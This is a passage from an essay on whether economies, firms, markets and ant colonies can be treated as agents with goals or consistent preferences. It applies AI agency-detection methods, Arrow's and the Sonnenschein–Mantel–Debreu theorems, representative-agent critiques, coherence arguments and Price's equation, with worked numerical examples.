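The philosopher G.A. Cohen replied to Elster that Marxists could supply the missing mechanism. They could show that someone deliberately maintains an institution for its benefits, or that a process like Darwinian selection preserves institutions with such benefits. Elster agrees that selection can do this in principle, and counts competition among firms as a partial case. The view that competition steers an economy towards profit or growth can therefore pass his test, provided that its defenders can describe the feedback loop in each case.

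However, selection can do less than a person with a goal. Elster names three abilities that natural selection lacks: accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, passing up one improvement to wait for a better one, and aiming ahead of a moving target. Sundt saw a similar limit in his boats, each of which had improved until any further small change would do more harm than good. If a better boat needed a new hull and a new rig, and either one alone made the boat worse, sailors who tried them separately would reject both. A designer who understood boats could make both changes at once.

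An individualist can therefore accept that selection gives an industry an objective and still deny that the industry wants anything. Showing that an economy wants growth in the way a person wants something would require a case in which the economy gave up growth now for more growth later, without any firm, bank or government in it having planned that trade-off.

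## How to test whether a system has goals

Dennett's test for goals is whether treating a system as if it had them helps us predict what it will do, but almost everything passes. We can predict a thermostat very well by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a broken thermostat, which always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, fits the same goal, and that one could even credit a rock with the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. The goal of valuing every outcome equally fits any behaviour, because a system with that goal has no reason to prefer one action to another.

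Dennett requires the predictions to be useful, but their usefulness depends on what other ways of predicting the observer has. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't, so we don't need to attribute that desire to it. An observer who had never heard of Newton might find it helpful to do so, although the stone would be the same. Attributing a desire is more useful for the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because a mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

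No theory predicts economies as accurately as Newtonian physics predicts the motion of objects. So if "capital wants to grow" predicts investment better than the alternatives, capital may have a goal, or the alternatives may just be poor.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if it follows a rule that links what it has just observed and done to what it does next. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best available action towards it, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with equal odds, works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each description, and applies Bayes' rule:

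P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules. A rule that must be exactly right in dozens of details raises the average only slightly, because most of the other rules would have predicted something else.

In one test, a triangle moved through a simple maze that contained four coloured balloons. The test compared two explanations of its movement: that it was an agent that wanted one of the balloons, or that it was a device that chose each move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it.

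| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Indirectly to a distant balloon | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The indirect route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but a goal still explained the path better because the balloon was so hard to reach. Neither description predicted the random moves well, though the device description did slightly better. The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent description did better only if it allowed for a change of goal.

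In these trials the experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so any goal was theirs. The calculation can't detect this, which seriously limits its use in determining whether a goal belongs to a company or to the people running it.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour "if their actions influenced the world in a different way". By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to argue that we cannot identify agents just by looking at what they actually do.

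In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, 0.30. If the ice then gets worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, a mouse that wants cheese will learn to head left in order to slide right. If it still heads right after it has had time to learn about the new ice, it is probably following a habit.

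A further experiment can show whether the mouse wants something for its own sake or only as a means to something else. We make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it stands. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

A thermostat fails the causal test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. Similarly, Alchian's industry can adapt to higher wages even if no firm in it does.

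*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the causal test requires someone to label certain variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as facts about how the world works. If we describe the same mouse without labelling any variables this way, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent.

### How much a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. To calculate it, we choose a candidate goal and model a system that pursues that goal with a given level of skill but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. We then find the skill level at which the model best predicts the real system's actions. The score is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigns to those actions at that level, minus the same average for random guessing.

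Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives its actions an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because such consistent behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

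The score falls when a goal is easy to achieve. In a simulated world with a cliff and a target, the best strategy scored 37.8 when the target was one square and 21.4 when it was two. Similarly, if almost any price would make money in an industry, its firms' profits are poor evidence that they seek profit.

A low score may also reflect a lack of skill, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully. A shop might earn £20,000 by setting prices at random and £100,000 by making full use of what its staff know. If it actually earns £60,000, its goal-directedness is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. A more capable rival could earn far more and still have lower goal-directedness, if it used a smaller share of its ability.

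Behaviour can also mislead because a system may pursue a goal only while doing so serves another goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore studied a language model's internal activity as well as its behaviour as it navigated small mazes. The model always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers recovered a rough map from the model's internal activity that included the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map.

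A stricter check, described in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), is whether we can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs. For an organisation, the natural place to look is its forecasts, minutes and budgets. These are much easier to read than a neural network, though people sometimes write them to impress an audience.

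### Does the whole adapt, or only its members?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that we may be able to predict a termite colony's behavior well by assuming it has the goal of building a mound, even if no single termite has that goal. But Kenton and colleagues' procedure can't always distinguish a group agent from several agents with the same goal. When they applied it to a human and a robot with a shared goal, it identified only one agent.

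Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as one agent if a model with a single decision-maker correctly predicts what the group does, even after someone changes the conditions. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighed the benefits against the harm from the world's total pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one player with its own utility function. Their baseline prediction was that nothing would change.

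| How each country decided | Prediction error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others | 95% lower |
| Median vote | 89% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9% higher |

So whether a country behaved like an agent depended on its voting rule. This fits List and Pettit's view that organisation matters. However, the simulation made it easy for the single-player model to succeed, because the countries' utility functions had the same mathematical form as the citizens'.

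For example, a company might make an item for £2 and sell 100 − 10p of them a day at a price of £p. Its profit is highest at £6. If customers become more sensitive to price, so that sales are 100 − 12.5p, the best price falls to £5. A company that moves to £5 passes the causal test. One that always charges three times its costs stays at £6 and fails, although £6 was the best price before the change.

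Even if the company passes, one pricing manager may have done all the adapting. We could test this by paying managers for sales instead of profit. If the price then falls below £5, the managers' goals explain it better than the company's. But if audits and budgets bring the price back to £5 whoever the managers are, we have a reason to attribute the goal to the company. An individualist would reply that the goal belongs to the board or the owners, so we would have to vary their aims too.

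A central bank with an inflation target can look very like a thermostat. Suppose it aims for 2 per cent inflation and raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for every point inflation exceeds the target. The rule and the goal describe its behaviour about equally simply, so Orseau and colleagues' comparison would hardly distinguish between them. But suppose higher interest rates began to increase inflation, perhaps because companies passed on their borrowing costs. A bank that only followed the rule would keep raising rates and make inflation worse, while one that wanted 2 per cent inflation would cut them once its economists understood the change.

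Real central banks have faced a milder version of this. After the 2008 financial crisis, when interest rates were close to zero, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England bought bonds to support their economies. This is easier to explain by a goal than by a fixed rule about interest rates. The banks' committee members did the adapting, but the bank itself is a good candidate for an agent if members who privately prefer 3 per cent inflation still vote for policies that aim for 2 per cent, and if their successors do the same. The bank can be an agent even if a government set its target, because an agent can get its goals from someone else.

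The case for treating a market as an agent is weaker. Suppose that at a price of £p a sack, mills supply 10p thousand sacks of flour a day and buyers want (120 − 10p) thousand. The price settles at £6, and buyers get 60,000 sacks a day. If the government caps the price at £4, mills supply only 40,000 sacks, while buyers want 80,000. The cap stops the price from rising to end the shortage, so we can see whether the shortage ends some other way.

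The market's members do adapt. Buyers queue, and some mills may sell poorer flour or charge more in secret. If people only queue, the queue will grow until the wait costs them £4 a sack on top of the £4 they pay. At a total cost of £8, they want only 40,000 sacks, so supply and demand are equal again. This is weak evidence that the market was aiming at balance, because queues grow whenever people want more than they can get.

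A more demanding goal would be getting flour to the people who want it. If buyers could pay the mills half of what they lose by waiting, the mills would receive £6 and produce 20,000 more sacks, and both sides would be better off. An agent with this goal would look for a way to arrange that, perhaps through a subsidy, but the market as a whole does not. Secret sales have a similar effect, but buyers and sellers make them for their own reasons. The same is true of Friedman's cigarette companies, which produced more under a wartime price cap.

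### What the tests leave open

Every test requires someone to decide where the system ends. Abel and colleagues give the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For the flour market, we could draw the boundary around the mills and buyers, or include the voters and politicians who control the cap. If voters got tired of queuing and had the cap repealed, the larger system would have adapted but the smaller one would not.

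Abel and colleagues conclude that agency always depends on such choices. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a matter of perspective, and proposes to identify agents by how they process information. Despite the dependence on choices, two people who agree on what the system is and what counts as its action can still discover whether it adapts. But people who mean different things by "the economy" can't settle a dispute about it.

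The same behaviour can also fit many goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or later. Similarly, output, profits and capital often grow together, so an economy's history may not show which of them it pursues, if any. Rajcic and Søgaard add that when two mice respond to each other, the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The calculations are much harder for an economy with millions of people. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a particular model fits a system.

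More experiments could narrow down the possible goals, but we can rarely run them on whole economies. MacDermott and colleagues' score requires trying different strategies in the system's environment, and the causal test requires changing the effects of actions while holding other things fixed. Governments introduce price caps and new inflation targets, but often during wars or crises that also change much else. Companies are more promising subjects because there are many of them and researchers can compare those that face a change with similar ones that don't.

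## Whether an economy has consistent preferences

Suppose a city council has some money left over and can build a flood wall, repair the subway or cut taxes. Its three members rank the options differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Wall | Subway | Tax cut |
| Member 2 | Subway | Tax cut | Wall |
| Member 3 | Tax cut | Wall | Subway |

Two of the three council members prefer the wall to the subway, two prefer the subway to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the wall. No utility function fits this cycle, although each member's own ranking is consistent. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the votes. If the council first compares the wall with the subway, and then the winner with the tax cut, it will cut taxes. If it starts with the subway and the tax cut, it will build the wall.

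Arrow proved that no other voting rule completely solves the problem. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- *Consistency.* The group's ranking is complete and has no cycles, whatever rankings the members have.
- *Unanimity.* If every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- *Independence.* How the group ranks x against y depends only on how its members rank x against y.
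- *No dictator.* There is no member whose preferences the group always follows.

Governments still need a way to compare policies, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a large literature deals with the resulting trade-offs. Some groups avoid the problem because their members' rankings fit a pattern. For example, if a council is choosing only a tax rate, and each member prefers rates closer to their own favourite, majority voting produces no cycles.

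Arrow's theorem doesn't settle whether an economy has consistent preferences. Its independence condition excludes information about how strongly people want things, but buyers reveal some of this by what they are willing to pay. We therefore have to look at what a population buys.

### A town that changes its mind

Economists use the weak axiom of revealed preference to test whether a shopper's choices are consistent. Someone who buys x when they could have afforded y should not later buy y when they can afford x, unless their tastes have changed.

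Imagine a town of two people who trade with the outside world at prices they can't affect. Rosa owns 100 loaves of bread and always consumes three loaves with each bottle of wine. Tom owns 100 bottles and always consumes three bottles with each loaf. Each sells what they own and buys what they want.

| | Loaf £2, bottle £1 | Loaf £1, bottle £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's income | £200 | £100 |
| Tom's income | £100 | £200 |
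| Rosa consumes | 85.7 loaves, 28.6 bottles | 60 loaves, 20 bottles |
| Tom consumes | 20 loaves, 60 bottles | 28.6 loaves, 85.7 bottles |
| The town consumes | 105.7 loaves, 88.6 bottles | 88.6 loaves, 105.7 bottles |

At the first set of prices, the town has £300 and buys the first total, though it could have bought the second for £283. At the second set, it again has £300 and buys the second total, though it could have bought the first for £283. The town's choices are therefore inconsistent, even though Rosa and Tom are each consistent and neither their tastes nor their property changed. This happens because Rosa is the one who likes bread, and expensive bread makes her richer.

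In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed how far this can go. Let p be the list of prices. Consumer i starts with a bundle of goods eᵢ and wants to consume xᵢ(p), so their excess demand is zᵢ(p) = xᵢ(p) − eᵢ. The population's excess demand, Z(p), is the sum of these. It has three properties that each person's excess demand also has:

1. *Continuity.* A tiny change in prices never makes Z(p) jump.
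2. *Walras's law.* p · Z(p) = 0, which means that what people want to buy is worth as much as what they want to sell.
3. *Homogeneity of degree zero.* Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive λ, so doubling every price changes nothing.

According to the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, no other property carries over. For any function f with these three properties, and any minimum price above zero, however low, there is a population of ordinary, consistent consumers for whom Z(p) = f(p) at all prices above that minimum. A population can therefore violate the weak axiom, and it can have many equilibria, some of them unstable.

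Chiappori and Ekeland, in *Individual Excess Demands*, give a short proof. Let Vᵢ(p) be the highest utility that consumer i can reach at prices p. A higher price hurts people who buy the good and helps people who sell it, so a consumer's purchases point in the opposite direction to the slope of Vᵢ:

zᵢ(p) = −∇Vᵢ(p) / λᵢ(p), with λᵢ(p) positive.

For a given Vᵢ, almost any choice of λᵢ gives purchases that some utility function would produce. We can therefore take at least as many consumers as there are goods, with slopes that point in sufficiently different directions, and scale each person's purchases at each set of prices so that the total equals f(p).

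The problem remains even if people are very alike, according to the economist Alan Kirman in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He and Karl-Josef Koch had shown that the theorem still holds if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

The theorem is about what is possible, and real populations may be more consistent. Jerison (1997) notes in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* that data on a country's total purchases over time rarely violate even a stricter version of the axiom. This is weak evidence of consistency, though, because most countries get richer. If this year's purchases were unaffordable ten years ago, the earlier choice can't contradict the later one.

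Even perfectly orderly total demand would not show that the economy has a preference. Kirman describes an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which people's tastes are so spread out that total demand becomes well behaved, with a single stable equilibrium. The people don't have to maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets.

### The representative consumer

Many economic models treat all the consumers in a country as one person, the representative agent, whose choices match the population's total. Kirman's account of why economists adopted this device suggests that it doesn't support List's argument that we should believe in group agents if our best explanations need them. Economists wanted models of the whole economy to rest on individual choice, and they wanted each model to have a single stable equilibrium. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem showed that ordinary assumptions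 about individuals can't guarantee one, so economists assumed a single individual instead.

Kirman gives an example of how treating an economy as a single consumer can mislead. When Americans' incomes change, their total spending changes less than a single rational consumer's would, given how long the income changes last. Some economists tried to explain this by giving the representative consumer more complicated expectations about the distant future. Richard Clarida reproduced the pattern with a population of ordinary people of different ages saving for retirement, so what looked like one consumer's foresight came from adding up people at different stages of life.

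In the 1950s W.M. Gorman worked out when a population's demand depends only on prices and total income. This requires everyone to spend an extra pound in the same way. If a rich lawyer would spend 2p of it on bread and a poor student 20p, moving a pound from one to the other changes the demand for bread even though total income stays the same. Gorman later showed that this condition essentially requires people either to have identical tastes and divide their spending in the same proportions at every income, or to all spend any extra income on the same single good.

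A representative can also exist under weaker conditions if we restrict how income is divided. For example, people's tastes can differ if each person divides their spending in the same proportions at every income and always receives a fixed share of total income. Rosa and Tom meet the first requirement but not the second, because their shares of total income change with the price of bread.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask a different question. Economists usually give the representative the same kind of utility function as the people in the model, V(x; a), where x is what a person gets and a is some trait such as patience. Jackson and Yariv ask when a representative with some trait ā could stand in for a population with weights λᵢ:

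Σ λᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢxᵢ; ā).

The left side is the average of people's utilities, and the right side is the representative's utility from the average amount. They prove that the two are equal for every division of goods only if V(x; a) = c · x + h(a). Utility must therefore be linear, so the hundredth loaf is worth as much as the first, and a person is indifferent between £50,000 and a coin toss for £100,000 or nothing.

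The difficulty arises even if people have the same preferences. Suppose two people each get utility √x from x pounds. If they share £100 equally, their average utility is √50, or about 7.1. If one of them has it all, the average is 5. The average amount of money is £50 either way, so a representative who cares only about that amount would value the two cases equally.

People who share a single outcome, such as a park, don't face this problem, but their joint preferences may still differ in kind from their individual ones. Suppose two people make a joint choice by weighting their utilities equally. One values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit today, and the other at 50 per cent. On average they value next year's benefit at 70 per cent, so they would take 100 units now over 125 next year. But they would choose 125 units in eleven years over 100 in ten, because the impatient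 one hardly cares about either and the patient one's preference determines the choice. Ten years later, if they still discount the same way, they will switch to the 100 units. Neither would do this alone. Jackson and Yariv had proved in earlier work that no such average of people with different degrees of patience is consistent over time.

A representative consumer whose purchases exactly match a population's combined purchases may still disagree with everyone in it about whether a change makes them better off. Jerison's example has two consumers with equal incomes and two goods, one of which doubles in price. Each consumer would need 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but their representative would need only 12 per cent more. If both incomes rose by 50 per cent when the price doubled, the representative would be better off than before, but both consumers would be worse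 off.

This can happen because the representative's preferences come entirely from the pair's total purchases. Jerison built the example by changing what the consumers buy when they are worse off than in either of the two situations being compared. This doesn't change how each consumer ranks those two situations, but it changes the totals that determine the representative's ranking.

The disagreement is usually much smaller. In Jerison's first example, from 1984, removing it took less than 0.5 per cent of total income. The larger example includes a good that people buy less of as they get richer. With the preferences that economists usually assume in models of whole economies, the largest gap in his examples was under 3.4 per cent. An economist forecasting growth may reasonably ignore such a gap. But it matters if we want to know whose preferences the representative has, since they can differ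 from every real person's. In *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, Jerison (2023) adds that a representative can exist even when the division of income is not the best one by any standard that combines people's welfare.

### Who owns what

The effect of wealth is easiest to see in a closed economy with one unit of bread and one of wine. Ana spends three quarters of her income on bread and the rest on wine, while Ben spends a quarter on bread and the rest on wine. If Ana owns a share s of both goods, the fraction of all spending that goes on bread is

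k = ¾s + ¼(1 − s).

The amounts of bread and wine are equal, so the price of bread relative to wine is k/(1 − k).

| | Ana owns 80% of both goods | Ana owns 20% of both goods |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on bread | 65% | 35% |
| Price of bread relative to wine | 1.86 | 0.54 |
| Ana consumes | 0.92 bread, 0.57 wine | 0.43 bread, 0.08 wine |
| Ben consumes | 0.08 bread, 0.43 wine | 0.57 bread, 0.92 wine |

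Ana and Ben like what they liked before, and the economy has the same amounts of bread and wine, but an observer who saw only the prices might conclude that the economy's preferences had shifted away from bread. As long as Ana owns 80 per cent, a single consumer who spends 65 per cent of her income on bread would represent the pair. After the transfer, we need a different consumer, who spends 35 per cent on it.

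In equilibrium, this economy still maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, as Negishi (1960) proved for competitive economies in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, which is the utility they would get from one more pound.

We can check this for Ana and Ben. Let Ana's utility be ¾ ln(bread) + ¼ ln(wine), and Ben's the same with the fractions swapped. An extra pound then adds 1/income to a person's utility, so the weights are proportional to income. If Ana owns 80 per cent, the market maximises 0.8 × Ana's utility + 0.2 × Ben's. The best division gives Ana

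(0.8 × ¾) / (0.8 × ¾ + 0.2 × ¼) = 0.92

of the bread, which is exactly what she buys. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) describes a related result for people with fixed budgets whose utility doubles when they have twice as much of everything. The equilibrium then maximises the product of their utilities, each raised to the power of that person's budget. The price in a market of Kelly bettors similarly weights each trader's belief by wealth.

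This weighted sum is a poor candidate for the economy's goal, because we have to find the equilibrium before we can find the weights. Under Negishi's assumptions, almost any outcome in which nobody could gain without someone else losing maximises the sum for some set of weights, so we can predict little about what an economy will do from knowing that it maximises such a sum. An agent's goals should also help to explain how it responds when prices change, but these weights themselves change with prices and ownership. If Ana owned all the bread and Ben all the wine, a higher price for bread would increase Ana's weight.

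Many climate models use Negishi's weights. In RICE, a model of the climate and the world economy developed by William Nordhaus and colleagues, the weights make an extra dollar of consumption count equally everywhere. Moving money from rich countries to poor ones therefore brings no benefit in the model. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, compares the result to "one dollar, one vote".

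When Lang weighted everyone's welfare equally instead, the best worldwide carbon price for 2025 was about 15 per cent higher, mainly because Africa counted for more. In the model, Africa has the fastest-growing population and suffers the most from additional warming, and its preferred carbon price is more than twice that of the United States. If rich regions could also charge more for carbon than poor ones, total emissions were 21 per cent lower than with Negishi's weights.

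Nordhaus has pointed out that this kind of calculation can either simulate competitive markets or compare policies by their effects on welfare. Negishi's weights suit the first use, but to justify using them to compare policies, someone would have to argue that a person's welfare matters more if they are rich.

### Can a market be exploited?

A common argument in AI research suggests that successful systems must have utility functions after all. Researchers call it a coherence argument, and it goes roughly like this:

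1. A system with inconsistent preferences will lose resources. For example, the city council could plan a tax cut, pay a small fee to switch to the subway, another to switch to the wall, and a third to return to the tax cut.
2. Competition removes systems that keep losing resources this way.
3. So the systems that remain behave as if they maximised a utility function.

The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that financial markets have no utility function, although they seem an ideal example of consistent preferences because it is very hard to take money from them reliably. The assets each member of a market holds depend on how wealth is distributed among the members, which an outsider can't infer from prices. Two markets with the same prices but different histories may therefore respond differently to the same offer.

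Inconsistent preferences don't make a market exploitable, because its members only accept trades they expect to benefit from. The town of Rosa and Tom fails the consistency test, but no series of voluntary trades could leave both of them worse off by their own standards, as long as they understand what they are trading.

Wentworth compared a market to a committee in which each member has a veto. If one member cares only about having pepperoni on a pizza and the other only about having mushrooms, one of them will veto any swap, so the committee will keep whichever topping it has. Its preferences are incomplete, because it prefers neither topping but isn't willing to swap back and forth, as it would be if it were indifferent. Wentworth argued that, for any finite set of options, a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles.

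In reply, the AI researcher Nate Soares accepted that a market may have no consistent ranking of total quantities of goods, but thought it could still rank the possible ways of dividing them among its members. This ranking would still have gaps, because Ana and Ben would disagree about which of them should be rich. Soares argued that sensible members would sign contracts that fill these gaps, because they would gain by doing so.

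*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument with an example of two people who share a pizza. By then, Wentworth had accepted Soares's point.

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

From time to time someone offers John and David a different pizza, and they accept only if both prefer it. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gives up that veto, the pair has a complete ranking, from best to worst, of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

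Suppose David and John will receive one offer. They are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Without a contract, they refuse either offer and end up with mushroom or anchovy. With the contract, they accept either offer and end up with anchovy or pepperoni. David gains 2 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so he gains 0.5 on average. John loses 1 in the first case and gains 2 in the second, so he also gains 0.5 on average. The contract leaves the chance of anchovy at one half and replaces the one-half chance of mushroom with a one-half chance of pepperoni.

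If the second offer is three times as likely as the first, the same contract would leave David worse off by 0.25 on average. The pair can solve this by making David's promise apply at random, with a probability of one third. The chance of anchovy is then the same as without a contract, and each of them gains 0.25.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of this kind has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. They also challenge economists who say that real markets have no representative agent. If those economists are right, the members of a market must be missing out on contracts that would benefit all of them, and someone could get rich by arranging the contracts for a fee.

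Ana and Ben could sign a contract like this, agreeing to pool everything they owned and split the income equally. Their total purchases would then always match those of one consumer who spent half her income on bread. But they would have to sign before they knew who would be rich, because once Ana owns 80 per cent, she has no reason to sign. Most people learn whether they were born rich long before they are old enough to sign a contract.

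### Why the contracts may not appear

The pizza contract works because David and John agree about which offers are likely. Suppose instead that each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he will be the one who has to give way. No choice of probabilities would then make the contract attractive to both. Wentworth and Lorell recognise this problem and suggest that people who disagree could also bet with each other or buy insurance. That might work, but they don't prove that it would.

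Contracts also cost money to write and enforce. When the offer of anchovy arrives, John will want to break his promise, so someone has to make him keep it. To get better terms, David might also exaggerate how much he hates giving up anchovy. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that bargaining between people who know only their own valuations can't always capture every possible gain. So a contract may be missing because it would cost more to arrange than it is worth, rather than because someone has overlooked an easy profit.

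The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the coherence argument itself. He points out that the theorems people usually cite don't show that a system without a utility function must lose anything. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that someone maximises expected utility if and only if their preferences meet four conditions. One of these is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't show that people who violate this condition will waste resources.

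People often neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. Someone torn between a job in Paris and one in Rome may still be torn if the Paris employer adds £1,000 to the salary. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra money would decide the matter. They risk giving up the better-paid Paris job for Rome, and then giving up Rome for the Paris job without the extra £1,000. But they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They can follow this rule without deciding whether they prefer Paris or Rome.

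In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned this idea into a formal rule and proved that it works, even when the future is uncertain. A person who follows the rule looks ahead at the available plans and never picks one they consider worse than another, but their preferences can stay incomplete. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was arbitrary and doesn't show that it prefers water.

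David and John could use Petersen's rule too. Before any offer comes, each expects to do better if they accept the two disputed changes than if they refuse them, so they should plan to accept both. They don't need to settle whether the pair prefers anchovy to mushroom in general. A competent group could therefore take gains that benefit all its members, as Soares says it would, without becoming the utility maximiser that Wentworth and Lorell say it would become. It may be hard to tell from a single series of choices whether a group is a utility maximiser, because its plan may also be the best one according to some utility function.

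But someone has to compare the plans and then make sure the members stick to the one they chose. A company's board can do this, and the members of a small partnership can do it by contract. Millions of buyers and sellers have nobody to do it unless a government acts on their behalf. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding certain losses. Wentworth's original description therefore still fits most real markets. Outsiders can't easily take money from these markets, but the markets pass up gains that their members could share.

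## When selection makes a colony, an ecosystem or an industry act as one unit

An ant colony has no board or contract to hold its members to one plan, so if it acts as one unit, natural selection must have made it do so. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared ant colonies to organisms in 1911, and biologists have since applied the word "superorganism" to many kinds of group. It took them until the last two decades to work out mathematically when the word applies.

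### Selection between groups and within them

Suppose some animals help their group and others don't. Each animal has two offspring, plus five times the share of helpers in its group, minus one if it helps. One group has eight helpers and two non-helpers, and another has two helpers and eight non-helpers.

In the first group, each helper has 5 offspring and each non-helper has 6. In the second, each helper has 2 and each non-helper has 3. Helpers have fewer offspring than non-helpers in both groups, but the first group, which has more helpers, produces 52 offspring and the second only 28. Helpers produce 44 of the 80 offspring, so if offspring behave like their parents, the share of helpers rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

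An equation by the population geneticist George Price separates the two effects:

change in p = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + average over groups of Cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ).

Here pᵢ is the share of helpers in group i, and pᵢⱼ is 1 if animal j in that group is a helper and 0 if not. wᵢ and wᵢⱼ are the numbers of offspring for the group and for the animal, each divided by the population's average. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them.

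| | Between groups | Within groups | Change in share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups, as above | +9 points | −4 points | +5 points |
| The same groups, but all members of a group have equally many offspring | +9 points | 0 | +9 points |
| One group of ten helpers, one of ten non-helpers | +25 points | 0 | +25 points |

Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, used this equation to ask when we can treat a group as an agent that maximises something. They borrowed the format of an optimisation problem from economics. The agent is the group, its options are the bodies and behaviours its members could have, and the quantity to maximise is the group's expected reproductive success. Anyone can describe any group this way, so they required the description to match what happens to the genes. They looked for six links:

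1. If every group does as well as possible, no gene is expected to become more or less common.
2. In that case, no rare new variant can spread either.
3. If all groups fall equally short of the best, no gene is expected to become more or less common.
4. In that case, at least one new variant could spread.
5. If some groups do better than others, each gene's expected change equals its covariance with the groups' success.
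6. If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, every group is doing as well as possible.

All six links hold if the members of each group are clones, because then there is no genetic variation within groups for selection to act on. If members differ genetically but something prevents any of them from out-reproducing the others, all the links hold except the fourth and sixth. The fourth fails because a group may need several members with the new gene to benefit from it, and while the gene is rare, its carriers may not be in the same group. The sixth fails because it depends on the fourth.

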